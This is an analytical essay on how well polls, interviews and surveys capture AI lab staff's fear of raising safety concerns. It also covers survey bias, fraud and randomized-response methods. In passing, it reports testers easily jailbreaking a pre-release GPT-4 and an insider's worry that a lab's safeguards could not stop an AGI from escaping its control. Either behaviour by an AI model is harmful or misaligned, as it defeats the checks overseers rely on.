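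Neither of the figures behind this gap supports a claim about frontier labs. Reporting a danger in a product your employer is about to sell is probably riskier than reporting a fault in software it bought, but lab staff may have more experience of arguing about AI risks at work. We can't tell from WRITER's sample which effect is larger. A lab could test its leaders' confidence with fairly little effort by asking them to predict the results of an anonymous staff survey before it goes out.

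### What Blind's verification fixes

Blind is an online forum where professionals discuss their employers anonymously after verifying a work email address. Blind can therefore link an account to a company without showing other users who owns it, whereas AIWI has to infer from recruitment routes and trivia questions whether an anonymous respondent works at a lab.

Blind doesn't seem to have used this advantage to ask about safety concerns. No Blind poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to be available on trust in leaders or willingness to speak up at a named AI company. Its recent polls are mainly about layoffs. Blind surveyed 3,543 verified US professionals from 13 to 20 May 2025, just after Microsoft announced job cuts, and 47% expected to lose their jobs within a year, according to The Hans India's *Nearly Half of US Professionals Fear Job Loss After Microsoft Layoffs*. The figure was 86% at the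 delivery company DoorDash. Blind also published results for Meta, Google and Nvidia.

A July 2026 Blind poll of 1,552 professionals in India came closer to surveying AI staff, but it was again about job cuts. ThePrint's *66% of AI workers in India expect job cuts* reported that about two-thirds of those in AI and machine learning expected layoffs or significant headcount cuts within three to six months. It did not single out frontier labs.

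The closest poll on trust is more than four years old. In mid-May 2022, Blind asked Meta employees on behalf of Fortune (2022) whether their confidence in Mark Zuckerberg's leadership had changed over the past year. About 33% were less confident, 27% were more confident and 40% reported no change. Because the question was about change, employees who had always trusted Zuckerberg and those who never had could both choose "no change". The question also covered his leadership in general, so someone could lose confidence in his business strategy and still expect him to act on a safety warning, or the reverse.

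Blind's ratings of Meta have since fallen, with the culture score down 39% from a 2024 peak and overall satisfaction down 25%, according to Gadget Review's *Meta Exec Admits Employees Feel Crushed by Zuckerberg’s Leadership*. Measuring from a peak makes the decline look as large as possible. The article also describes cuts to parts of employees' pay, and monitoring software on work devices that staff saw as surveillance. Unhappy employees at a company that monitors their computers might well hesitate to report a concern, but a low culture score could equally reflect the pay cuts.

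Fear of layoffs is different from fear of retaliation, but it may affect how people respond to the risk of retaliation. An employee who expects layoffs may keep quiet to avoid being chosen, while another may speak up because they feel they have little to lose. Gadget Review mentions Meta workers who openly hoped to be laid off so that they could collect severance pay. Blind's figures on job insecurity therefore don't show whether employees have become more or less willing to speak up.

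Blind's email verification keeps out most people who have never worked at the company and makes it harder for one person to answer many times. But an email address doesn't show what someone does, so a poll of verified Meta staff would mostly reach people who don't work on frontier models. Blind would have to ask respondents about their roles and take their word for it. People may also keep their accounts after leaving the job they verified.

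The email check doesn't affect who chooses to take part. Lately, Blind's users have often come to the site because they are worried. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The morale of tech workers is plunging as layoffs mount* (2026), Sunguk Moon, Blind's co-founder and chief executive, said the mood had gone from "personal career planning to mass anxiety". People with secure jobs and good managers may seldom open the app. A poll that starts on the day of a large layoff probably attracts even more users who are anxious.

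Blind gave a margin of error of three percentage points for its May 2025 survey. That is cautious compared with the usual formula, which gives about 1.6 points for a random sample of 3,543 people. But the stated margin can still mislead, because the formula covers only chance variation in a random sample, not differences between people who use Blind and people who don't. If worried employees were twice as likely to answer, the survey would overstate worry however large the sample. Results for single companies are less certain still, because even a random sample of 100 employees would have a margin of about ten points.

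Verification could also deter the people a survey of fear needs to reach, as Labenz suggested. The confirmation message goes to an inbox the employer controls, and a frightened employee may not want to leave that trace. Existing users might be easier to reach, because someone who joined Blind years ago to compare salaries has already verified. Mara would probably answer a Blind poll if she already had an account, but she wouldn't open one just to answer it.

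The existing Blind polls show only that some verified employees of the large companies that own frontier labs worry about losing their jobs, and that in 2022 a third of the Meta employees who answered had lost some confidence in their chief executive. A new poll could be limited to people with verified email addresses at OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors, and could ask separately about internal, external and public reporting. It could establish that some employees of a named lab expect retaliation, but not what share of the lab's employees do.

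## How far small, self-selected samples can be trusted

A poll's percentage can be wrong by chance, because 20 people drawn at random from a company will rarely match the whole workforce exactly. It can also be wrong because of selection, since the people who choose to answer may differ from those who don't. A larger sample reduces only the chance error, and nobody can work out the size of the selection error from the answers alone.

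### What chance alone allows

Some results from AIWI's first poll were unanimous, which makes their confidence intervals easy to calculate. If a share p of a company's staff hold a view and a pollster draws n of them at random, the probability that all n hold it is p^n. The usual 95% confidence interval excludes any p that would make a unanimous result less likely than 1 in 40, so its lower limit is 0.025^(1/n). For ten randomly chosen employees, that limit is about 69%.

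| Random respondents, all agreeing | Lower limit for the whole staff |
|---|---|
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 50 | 93% |
| 200 | 98% |

If twenty randomly chosen people all agree, that is good evidence that a large majority of the population does too. A divided sample of the same size is much less informative. AIWI's finding that 55% of respondents didn't know of their company's policy or couldn't find it could have come from six people out of 11. In a random sample, that would be compatible with a true share from 23% to 83%. If it came from 110 people out of 200, the range would be 48% to 62%.

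These ranges assume that the pollster drew people at random from a list of everyone in the group, called a sampling frame. AIWI's respondents chose to take part, so the ranges show only the minimum uncertainty in its figures.

### Who chooses to answer

Suppose that 3,100 of 10,000 AI workers have kept quiet about a concern. A survey link reaches all 10,000, and 10% of the quiet ones answer it, compared with 1% of the others. The pollster receives 310 answers from people who kept quiet and 69 from people who didn't, and reports that 82% of AI workers have kept quiet, when the true share is 31%.

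The response ratio in this example is ten, because people with the experience were ten times as likely to answer as people without it. More generally, if a share x of respondents report the experience and the response ratio is r, the true share is x / (x + r(1 − x)). The table applies this formula to the 82% in the Movchan survey that Mousicos reported.

| Response ratio | Who answers more readily | True share, if 82% of respondents kept quiet |
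|---|---|---|
| 10 | People who kept quiet, by far | 31% |
| 3 | People who kept quiet | 60% |
| 1 | Neither group | 82% |
| 1/3 | People who never kept quiet | 93% |

Nobody knows the ratio for that survey. Its majority would disappear at any ratio above about 4.6.

Chance and selection can also combine to make a small sample more misleading. If 11 people answered AIWI's first poll and all agreed, the share of the workforce who agree could still be as low as 72% by chance alone. If people who held the view were also three times as likely to answer, that share could be as low as 46%, which is a minority.

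There are good reasons to expect selection in both directions. Employees who have suffered retaliation may welcome the chance to talk about it. *Organizational Prevention and Management Strategies for Workplace Aggression Among Child Protection Workers*, the plan for a survey in Oslo, warns that staff who had experienced aggression might be more inclined to take part, which would inflate the results. The researchers planned to tell staff who had not experienced aggression that their answers mattered too, and to send several reminders to people who hadn't responded.

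Fear has the opposite effect, because it discourages people from answering. If Mara, the invented tester, thinks her employer might find out who answered, her safest choice is to close the page. The more frightened a workforce is, the more people will do the same, so a poll could even show fear falling when it had risen.

The direction of the bias probably depends on the question. Self-selected polls most likely overstate how many employees have experienced retaliation, since those who have suffered it have a grievance and perhaps less left to lose. But they probably understate how many expect retaliation, because those employees have a reason to avoid the poll.

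Self-selected samples probably overstate how willing employees say they are to report safety concerns. *Nonresponse Bias*, a chapter in a 2013 National Research Council review of survey research, describes an analysis of American surveys which found that people who do volunteer work are also more likely to answer surveys. Surveys with low response rates therefore overstate volunteering. Adjusting for age or sex doesn't correct this, because the difference also exists within each demographic group. Answering an unpaid poll about whistleblowing is a small act of speaking up, so these polls presumably attract people who are more willing than their colleagues to speak up in other ways. This bias is separate from the question of how often people who say they would report concerns actually do so.

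Ratios of three or ten would be extreme in conventional surveys. When the research group AI Impacts individually invited about 20,000 AI researchers to a 2023 survey on the future of AI, women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average researcher, according to the group's *FAQ*. In a Belgian health survey that the National Research Council describes, the estimate for poor health was 19% lower than in the census, which nearly everyone answered. If nonresponse caused the whole difference, people in poor health were roughly 0.8 times as likely to answer as everyone else, or a bit less.

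Selection bias is sometimes small. *Electronic Health Record Use Patterns Among Well-Being Survey Responders and Nonresponders* compared doctors who answered a well-being survey with colleagues who didn't, and found that the two groups were demographically similar. It also noted that earlier studies had consistently failed to find meaningful differences between respondents and nonrespondents. However, much of that earlier work compared early respondents with late ones, which reveals little about people who never answer. Doctors who admit to burnout also have less reason to worry about seeming disloyal than AI researchers who accuse their managers of retaliation.

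### Why the response rate matters

Without assumptions about who answers, a poll with a low response rate barely narrows the possible share of all staff who are afraid. If 60 of a lab's 3,000 employees answered and 48 of them (80%) reported fear, the true share could be anywhere from 1.6%, if none of the other 2,940 were afraid, to 99.6%, if all of them were. If 2,400 employees had answered and 80% had reported fear, the true share would be between 64% and 84%.

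Neither extreme is plausible for the smaller poll, but a narrower range requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer. A high response rate limits how wrong that assumption can be. If half the staff are afraid and 80% of the staff answer, frightened employees can be at most about 1.7 times as likely to answer as the others, which happens when all of the frightened employees and 60% of the others answer. If only 2% answer, they could all be frightened, and the ratio has no upper limit.

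Nonresponse bias in a survey percentage equals the share of people who didn't answer multiplied by the difference between those who answered and those who didn't. If 98% of staff don't answer a poll, and 40% of them are afraid compared with 80% of those who answer, the poll overstates fear by 39 percentage points. If the two groups don't differ, there is no bias at any response rate. Survey researchers disagree about how strongly response rates and bias are related in practice. The National Research Council cites a 2008 analysis of 59 studies that found very little correlation between nonresponse and bias. *Against All Odds*, a paper on random samples, cites a more recent analysis of 69 papers, which found that surveys with higher response rates tended to have less bias.

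Low response rates are a particular concern in surveys about the fear of speaking up, because that fear is also a reason not to respond. In other surveys, they may matter less. The Pew Research Center compared a five-day survey that 25% of people answered with a longer, more rigorous one that 50% answered. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 measures and differed by four to eight points on the other seven. But both surveys started from a random sample, and most of the views Pew asks about have little to do with whether someone is willing to talk to a pollster.

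### Impostors and forwarded links

The calculations so far assume that every respondent belongs to the group, which can be badly wrong in openly advertised surveys. *Managing Sophisticated Fraud in Online Research* describes a study in which 3,561 people completed an eligibility questionnaire between March 2022 and April 2023. The researchers classified 3,177 of them (89%) as fraudulent and 228 as eligible. While they recruited solely online, 31 of 879 responses were eligible. After they switched to local, offline recruitment, 147 of 228 responses were eligible.

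A pollster who promises anonymity cannot use some of the checks that exposed the fraud. Almost half of the fraudulent respondents shared an IP address with another respondent, and a similar share had map coordinates that appeared more than 25 times. AIWI promises not to track IP addresses in its 2026 poll. That promise is sensible when respondents are afraid, but it makes repeat responses from one person harder to detect.

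AI is another possible source of false answers. In a 2025 paper summarised in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), Sean Westwood described building and testing an autonomous AI respondent, and concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others had overstated the danger. Two of the five have worked for or advised Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes an analysis, partly written by Prolific employees, that did not find widespread use of chatbots. Natalia Pinzón, an outside researcher who called the analysis rigorous, said coordinated fraud by humans was a broader problem.

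People usually commit large-scale survey fraud for money, and AIWI doesn't advertise any payment, so it is unlikely to face thousands of fake employees. But a handful could distort a small poll. If seven of 14 genuine employees report fear and six activists with a forwarded link say the same, the result rises from 50% to 65%. A company's supporters could lower it just as easily. *Strategies for the Identification and Prevention of Survey Fraud* recommends using a different trackable link for each recruitment channel and sharing the survey only with closed groups on social media. AIWI used a separate link for each company in its first poll. The paper's authors acknowledge that their own rules for removing answers were subjective and that they could not know whether they had caught every false one.

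Forwarded links distort a poll even when everyone who uses them is genuine. An employee angry about rushed safety tests might send the link to four friends who are angry about the same tests, and the pollster would then count five complaints about one event. Visokay, Boudreau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Randomized Recruitment Driven Sampling* that people tend to recruit others like themselves, and that because each wave of respondents chooses the next, nobody knows how likely any given person was to be invited. Ordinary estimates for the whole population are therefore invalid.

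Respondent-driven sampling, in which respondents invite colleagues to take part, is a partial remedy. Researchers ask each respondent how many eligible people they know and give less weight to the answers of well-connected people, who had more chances to be invited. An employee who knows 50 colleagues in the group counts a tenth as much as one who knows five. This works only if respondents choose at random which colleagues to invite, and Visokay and colleagues report that respondents routinely don't.

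Visokay and colleagues propose that researchers ask respondents for a list of their contacts and pick names from it at random. In an experiment with Bangladeshi garment workers during the COVID-19 pandemic, this produced less biased estimates than letting respondents recruit. They recommend it only for groups that carry little stigma, because members of other groups may not want to identify each other. The method would probably fail at an AI lab for the same reason, since an employee who is afraid to answer a poll about whistleblowing is unlikely to give the pollster a list of colleagues.

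### Whether frightened people answer honestly

Some frightened employees will take part in a survey but hide their fear. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment at two factories of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023, *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*). Interviewers surveyed 2,245 workers by phone about harassment by their supervisors. When asked directly, 9.9% of workers reported threats, 1.5% physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment.

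For other workers, chosen at random, the survey system automatically recorded some answers as "yes" whatever the worker said. A supervisor who saw a leaked "yes" could not tell whether the worker had complained or the system had inserted it. Researchers can still estimate how many workers answered "yes", because they know how often the system inserts one. If it turns 20% of answers into "yes" and 44% of the recorded answers are "yes", the share of workers who answered "yes" themselves is (44 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 30%.

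With this protection, the estimates rose to 13.5% for threats, 5.7% for physical harassment and 7.7% for sexual harassment. Reports of physical and sexual harassment roughly quadrupled. The response rate was 63%, and few workers refused to take part, since nearly all the nonrespondents were people the interviewers couldn't reach. Even so, direct questions missed most of the harassment that workers were willing to report under better protection.

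In the same experiment, the researchers stopped collecting the names of some factory workers' supervisors and production teams, so that leaked answers would be harder to trace. This did not significantly increase reports of harassment. AIWI's privacy promises for its 2026 poll also consist mostly of not collecting identifying details. Factory workers discussing harassment differ greatly from AI researchers discussing safety, but the result is a reason to doubt that removing identifying details is enough to make people candid.

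An older method leaves the randomising to respondents, who roll a die in private and must answer "yes" if it lands on one or two. Boudreau and colleagues consider this unsuitable for repeated use at work, because nervous respondents ignore the die and answer "no". Once enough of them do that, answering "yes" becomes incriminating again.

Automatic "yes" answers make estimates from small samples less precise. In a random sample of 50 people with a true rate of 30%, if the system had a one-in-five chance of turning each answer into "yes", the margin of error would grow from about 13 points to 17. Fixing the number of altered answers in advance reduces the extra error but protects respondents a little less if the data leak.

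Employees may also give a reassuring answer on a rating scale and then raise concerns in conversation. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (2026) describes a field study at a global consulting firm whose employees completed a short survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice interviewer. In 20–41% of 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, an employee rated something favourably and later raised a substantial concern about it. Some may have hidden the concern in the survey, while others may have thought things were good overall and mentioned a problem only when the interviewer asked for more detail.

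Anonymity is particularly hard to promise in small teams. If an employee gives her company, type of work and years of service, a colleague could probably identify her from those three answers. She can skip questions in AIWI's poll, but skipped questions are hard to interpret because they are not necessarily a sign of fear. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a survey of the AI community, found that only 39 of 796 participants declined to name their employer. The researchers took this as a sign that participants trusted the survey's anonymity. They may be right, but people who distrusted the survey could also have refused to start it. Participants who withheld details such as their gender or ethnicity seemed to report somewhat better experiences at work, and the researchers suspected that many of them had come mainly for the prize draw.

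### Questions that shape the answer

RAI UK, a British research programme on responsible AI, analysed nearly 4,000 AI researchers' answers to an open question about their concerns. The most common topic, deliberate misuse, appeared in 10.6% of answers, and RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that most researchers were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. AI Impacts asked directly about the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, and the median answer was at least 5%. These results are compatible, because a researcher may put the risk of extinction at 5% and still name misuse first.

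The same would probably happen in a survey of lab staff. If asked "What would make it hard for you to raise a safety concern?", they might mostly mention workload, weak evidence or not knowing whom to tell. More of them would report fear if asked "Do you fear retaliation?" The open question is better for finding out what is on people's minds, and the direct one for counting how many share a particular worry. A pollster who asks only the direct question can't tell whether fear is the main obstacle or one of several.

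A poll can mislead whether it includes former staff or leaves them out. Suppose 20 people answer, including five who left the company after a dispute. All five say they suffered retaliation, as do three of the 15 current employees. The combined figure is 40%, but among current staff it is 20%. A poll of current staff alone would miss everyone the company had pushed out, and they may be the people it treated worst. A pollster should include people who left recently and publish their answers separately.

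### What small polls can establish

Some findings don't require a random sample. One response from a genuine OpenAI employee is enough to show that someone there expects a worse review for raising a concern. In the imaginary lab with 3,000 staff, the poll could not show whether most staff were afraid, but it would show that at least 48 said they were. A board that had believed nobody was afraid would have learned something important, particularly if several of the 48 worked on the same safety team.

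Open answers are also useful for the reasons people give. AIWI's respondents mentioned subtle penalties, doubts about their own judgement and not knowing which agency to contact. Each calls for a different remedy, and a company can start on all three without knowing which is most common. Small samples are less useful for ruling out a reason, since the people who have it may not have answered.

Large gaps in awareness are the findings most likely to hold outside the sample. Over 90% of AIWI's respondents knew of no organisation that supports whistleblowers. For the true share to be below half, people who knew of none would have to be more than nine times as likely to answer as people who did. The opposite seems more likely, since AIWI is itself such an organisation. The 55% figure for company policies is less certain. The true share would be below half if the people counted in that figure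 were only 1.3 times as likely to answer as everyone else, though people interested enough to answer probably know more about their company's policy than their colleagues do.

### A survey that invited a known list

An earlier survey reached lab staff in a more controlled way. In spring 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, invited 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society to say what companies developing advanced AI should do about safety. Of these, 51 (55%) responded, including 25 lab staff (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*).

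The researchers sent reminders, discussed the subject with 21 people at an online workshop, and collected names separately from answers. They also published their questions and registered their analysis plan in advance. Readers can therefore see who was invited and calculate how much the missing answers could matter. About 50 of the 51 respondents agreed that labs should assess risks before deploying powerful models. Even if all 41 people who didn't answer disagreed, 54% of the invited experts would still agree. Readers can't do the same calculation for AIWI's first poll, because probably nobody knows how many people saw the link.

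That result applies only to the 92 people on the list. The researchers chose them for their expertise and acknowledged that the list probably favoured people they already knew. *New Survey*, their summary of the survey, names the 33 participants who agreed to be identified. Eleven of those worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic, and none gave OpenAI as their employer. OpenAI staff may have declined to take part or to be named, or there may have been few of them on the list.

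The subject was also less sensitive than retaliation. An employee who agrees that labs should assess risks is repeating something their company probably says in public. Respondents disagreed in only 4.5% of their 2,285 ratings, and the authors suspected that the abstract wording of the statements had made agreement easier. A survey with the same design might get far fewer answers if it asked these people whether their managers punish dissent.

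### A better survey of lab staff

A credible survey would start with complete staff lists from several labs, including contractors and people who left in the past year. The companies would give the lists to a trusted third party that neither they nor campaigners control, such as a university survey centre. This third party would send each person a single-use code and store the codes separately from the answers. That would keep impostors out, stop anyone from answering twice, and prevent companies from learning who had taken part. Invitations should go to personal email addresses where possible, since an employer can monitor work accounts.

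A lab survey could reduce self-selection by following the example of AI Impacts, whose survey invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people worried about extinction had no special reason to accept. It could invite staff to answer questions about their work, then explain the sensitive questions before asking for consent. AI Impacts also paid respondents and sent many reminders, and about 15% of the researchers it contacted took part. Payment would probably motivate highly paid lab staff less, and it could leave a record of who answered.

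The third party should publish how many people each company employed, how many it invited and how many answered. US government agencies must plan an analysis of nonresponse bias when they expect fewer than 80% of people to respond, and a lab survey could adopt the same rule. One way to analyze this bias is to choose some nonrespondents at random and try much harder to get them to answer two or three key questions. The National Research Council warns that such follow-ups are expensive and themselves need a high response rate.

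A simpler check is to see whether the result depends on the people most interested in the subject. AI Impacts looked separately at researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median estimate of the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment was also 5%. A lab survey could do the same with employees who had never thought much about whistleblowing. If they reported as much fear as everyone else, interest in the subject could not fully explain the result.

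The questionnaire should ask separately about what people have seen, what retaliation they expect, what retaliation they have experienced, whether they trust their leaders and whom they would tell. Questions about experienced retaliation could use the automatic "yes" answers from the Bangladeshi experiment. The questionnaire could also ask whether people have witnessed retaliation against a colleague. In an earlier survey of Bangladeshi garment workers that Boudreau and colleagues cite, 20% reported witnessing physical harassment but only 1% reported experiencing it. Witness reports can't be counted as separate cases, because several people may describe the same incident, but they can reveal problems that victims won't report. To protect people in small teams, the third party should not publish results for groups below a fixed size, such as ten respondents.

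Finally, the survey should ask the same questions every year, as AI Impacts has done almost without exception. Repetition is useful even if selection distorts each year's figure. Selection multiplies the odds of a "yes" by the response ratio, so if that ratio stays the same, the distortion cancels out when researchers compare the odds between years. For example, if the share of respondents reporting fear falls from 80% to 60%, the odds fall from 4 to 1.5, and the true odds fall by the same factor, whatever that ratio is. But the ratio can change if a company threatens a pollster or dismisses a well-known critic between surveys. A sudden drop in a company's response rate would be reason to doubt an apparent fall in fear there.

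## Interviews and confidential conversations

A questionnaire can record that someone kept quiet, but it reveals little about how they decided to. An interviewer can ask when the worry began, whom the person told, what they heard back and why they stopped. Nathan Labenz's account on The Cognitive Revolution of testing GPT-4 for OpenAI shows how much such detail adds.

Labenz joined a group of perhaps two dozen testers in late 2022. OpenAI gave them little guidance. It later gave them a version of the model that it expected to refuse prohibited requests, but the testers easily got it to comply. Labenz asked whether OpenAI had a launch date or a safety standard that the model had to meet first, and his contacts would not say. He considered going to the press but worried that publicity would draw more investment into AI. A friend suggested going to the board, and he told his contacts that he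 would. He said that after OpenAI removed him from the group, it hinted that METR, an organisation also testing the model, might find it harder to renew its access if it worked with people OpenAI didn't trust. A few weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT with better safeguards than it had shown him, and he dropped the matter.

A poll would record Labenz only as someone who reported internally and lost his access. The interview shows that OpenAI's secrecy had made the problem look worse to him than it was, and that he stopped largely because new evidence reassured him. It also shows that he was able to persist because he had no salary or equity at stake. This is only his own account, given almost three years later.

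Interviews can't show how common such experiences are. If six of 20 interviewees mention losing equity, it doesn't follow that the same is true of 30% of staff, or even of only 30% of the interviewees, because the interviewer may never have asked the other 14. A small number of interviews is better for discovering that a reason for silence exists. If a share q of staff have that reason, the chance that n randomly chosen interviewees include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For a reason that one employee in ten has, 20 interviews give an 88% chance and five give 41%. However, real interviewers don't choose people at random, and an interviewee who has the reason must also be willing to admit it.

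### The Gladstone interviews

In late 2022 the US State Department commissioned a study of AI risks from Gladstone AI, which GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes as a four-person firm. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) published the results in *Defense in Depth* in March 2024 and proposed, among other measures, a new US agency with power to license advanced AI. The department paid for the work but did not endorse it, and the title page states that the views are the authors' own.

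Gladstone consulted over 200 people in 13 months, but many had never worked at a lab. They included officials from the US, UK and Canadian governments, cloud providers, AI safety organisations, and security and computing experts, as well as what Harris and colleagues called "formal and informal contacts" at the frontier labs. Their executive summary gives no separate number for the lab contacts. According to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, these contacts included executives as well as researchers. An executive and a junior researcher would risk different things by criticising their company, so it would help to know how many of each took part.

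Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, reported for TIME that Gladstone had spoken to staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One person worried that their lab had what Gladstone called a "lax approach to safety" because it did not want to slow its work on more powerful systems. Another worked at a lab that believed it might soon build an artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most tasks at least as well as a person, and thought the lab had too few safeguards to stop such a system from escaping its control. An expert with "direct knowledge" of one lab's practices judged that it was gaming its safety tests, which a developer can do by adjusting a model to pass questions known in advance.

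Lab staff had already warned in public about the dangers of AI in general, but in private they criticised their own employers, which is much harder to do under one's own name. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that some were extremely concerned about how management's incentives affected key decisions. He also said that many were weighing the fact that they would probably lose their influence over later decisions if they went public.

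Losing influence overlaps with retaliation but isn't the same. A researcher who criticises her company in the press might keep her job and her pay, yet find that colleagues no longer consult her before a launch. Her managers might be punishing her, or they might have stopped trusting her with confidential plans. A law against dismissal would help her little in either case. Staying silent to keep influence may also appeal to conscientious people, because they can tell themselves, in some cases correctly, that they are working on the problem from the inside.

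Gladstone probably heard disproportionately from worried staff, since contented employees had less reason to come forward. Jeremie Harris called the project a "de-facto clearing house" for the concerns of researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe. The headline of the TIME article nonetheless refers to "employees at top AI labs" without the qualifier "some".

Neither Harris and colleagues, in their executive summary, nor Perrigo explained how they chose which private remarks to publish. They named neither the speakers nor their companies. This protects the speakers, but it also means that readers can't tell whether the complaints came from four labs or one, and any company can assume they were about a competitor. Some of the wording goes beyond what interviews can support. For example, Harris and colleagues wrote that "many" technical staff privately considered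 security at many labs inadequate against a sophisticated, sustained attempt to steal their technology. A claim about how common a view is needs at least a count of the people asked.

Critics focused on the authors' interests. According to *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), Mark Beall, one of the three authors, left Gladstone on publication day to launch a Super PAC, a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* called the timing strange for what appeared to be a non-political report. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* argued that the report, which cost taxpayers $250,000, seemed to double as promotion for the committee. Beall replied that the committee was bipartisan and wanted lawmakers from both parties to promote innovation and protect national security.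 His reply addresses party bias, but not the benefit that a campaign for AI safety gets from alarming quotations.

The authors also conceded that their case about future AI relied on theoretical arguments and experiments with weaker systems, an approach with "significant limitations". This weakens their forecasts more than their interviews, because an employee can accurately describe rushed safety work at her lab even if the authors are wrong about where AI is heading. The bigger problem with the interviews is that people who wanted a new regulator selected the remarks, and outsiders can't see what they left out.

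### What insiders told AIWI

AIWI spent much of 2024 talking to people before it launched Third Opinion, its first service for insiders. On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz said AIWI had talked with "a hundred insiders", but Koch corrected him, saying it had talked with 170 governance researchers "and some insiders as well". Governance researchers study how companies and governments should manage AI, and many have never worked at a lab. The episode's written notes describe the group as "over 100 governance researchers and insiders".

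The correction matters because "some" could mean five people or 50. If AIWI spoke to only five randomly chosen insiders, it had a 59% chance of missing a reason for silence that one employee in ten has. AIWI does not appear to have published its questions or transcripts, so only Koch's summaries of the findings are available. Those summaries don't always separate these conversations from the first poll or from well-known public cases.

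One theme is that insiders struggle to tell whether a worry is serious. Koch said the way forward is fairly easy when something is plainly illegal, but that many questions at frontier companies have no settled answer. His example was companies using new models internally before release. When he spoke in August 2025, he knew of no regulation covering the practice, and the people building the systems were often unsure what was acceptable.

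Many of the insiders believed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would fix glaring faults internally. This is a point in the companies' favour, and it's more credible coming from an organisation that campaigns against their secrecy. But the belief could also keep people quiet, because an employee who assumes her company fixes serious faults may conclude that a fault left unfixed for months can't be serious.

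Insiders had very little trust that regulators would understand a concern in the grey area. They had similar doubts about lawyers, and some felt that a lawyer wouldn't grasp the problem if they brought a vague worry. Koch was more optimistic about clear-cut cases. He suggested that if a company didn't fix a glaring fault, someone at a regulator would probably understand and act, but he did not make clear whether this was the insiders' view or his own. Every respondent to AIWI's poll lacked confidence in government, but they may have been thinking mainly of ambiguous cases, and might have more faith in an official who received evidence of an obvious lie.

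People who escalate a concern often don't think of themselves as whistleblowers, so they may get legal advice late or only by luck. Koch described a former Google employee who had raised concerns about research misconduct, lost their job and later settled with the company. The person said they were lucky that a friend knew a lawyer and that the lawyer had some experience of whistleblowing law. Koch said most people who escalate concerns have a good relationship with their employer, so seeking whistleblower advice feels like an extreme step. By the time they are ready to seek it, they may already have written emails that a court will read.

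These themes closely match AIWI's services. Third Opinion puts insiders in touch with experts who can help them assess a concern, and AIWI also refers people to lawyers and offers to explain the technical background to them. Koch may have been more likely to notice problems that his organisation could solve. But AIWI launched Third Opinion after most of these conversations, so it may equally have built the service around what people told it.

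### Doubting one's own judgement

Uncertainty about whether a concern is justified would make it harder for employees to speak up even at a company that never retaliated. An employee who raises a false alarm can waste colleagues' time and lose credibility she may need later. A respondent to AIWI's poll worried about turning minor issues into major crises, which is more a fear of being wrong than of being punished.

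The senior safety employee who spoke to AIWI rated their own judgement as an extremely high barrier, while junior staff often rated theirs lower. This may be because a false alarm from a senior person does more damage, as colleagues take it more seriously. Because AIWI asked about this barrier directly, the ratings don't show whether these employees would have mentioned it unprompted or ranked it above fear.

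Fear and doubt also interact. Suppose an employee speaks up only if p × b is greater than c, where p is the probability that her worry is justified, b is the good that a justified report would do and c is what she expects to suffer for making it. If b is 10 and c is 4, she needs to be more than 40% sure, so at 30% she keeps quiet. She would speak up if an independent expert convinced her that the probability was 50%, or if legal protection cut c to 2. We can't tell from her silence alone whether she lacks expert advice or protection. The expert might also persuade her that the probability is only 5%. Keeping quiet would then probably be the right decision, and no barrier would have stopped her.

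A company's secrecy can make p harder to estimate. Labenz could see that the safety measures in front of him were failing, but he didn't know what else OpenAI was preparing. Permanent employees have the same problem if they can see only their own team's work. Labenz recalled a former OpenAI employee, who thought that people there cared about safety, writing that he often couldn't tell the person next to him what he was working on. Such secrecy can prevent even colleagues who care about safety from telling each other whether a worry is justified.

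Better whistleblower protection would not give these employees the missing information. A company could help by letting its safety staff see other teams' test results, or by appointing someone with full access to answer questions in confidence. These measures would not reassure an employee who already knows the problem is serious and expects a worse performance review for reporting it.

### AI engineers outside the frontier labs

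The most relevant recent academic work is a University of Manchester study that its researchers presented as "Who Governs the Builders?". *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers* (Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins, 2026) draws on interviews with AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and university research teams. The university's press release, *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), also lists semiconductor manufacturing. Neither the release nor the paper's abstract gives the number of interviewees or names an employer. "Large technology companies" could include Google or Meta, so it is unclear whether any interviewee worked on frontier models.

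Vlasceanu and colleagues used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build categories from the interviews instead of testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand. Their central category was "ethical awareness without ethical agency", meaning that the engineers knew about harms and wanted to prevent them but could not affect what their organisations did. They report that every participant supported this finding, whatever their experience, speciality or type of employer. This unanimity is less striking than it would be in a poll, because grounded theory researchers look for a central category that fits as much of their material as possible.

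They identified five causes:

- engineers' work is often far removed from the people it affects, and responsibility is split along the way
- organisations hand ethics over to tools and checklists
- leaders reward speed over rigour
- commercial pressure wears down people's motivation
- engineers have to make ethical judgements for which nobody trained them

The list doesn't name retaliation, but Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, said in the press release that the engineers worked in organisations where "raising concerns costs you professionally". One participant thought that all the concerns were valid and that "none of them get raised". That can't be literally true of every workplace, but it describes how one engineer saw theirs.

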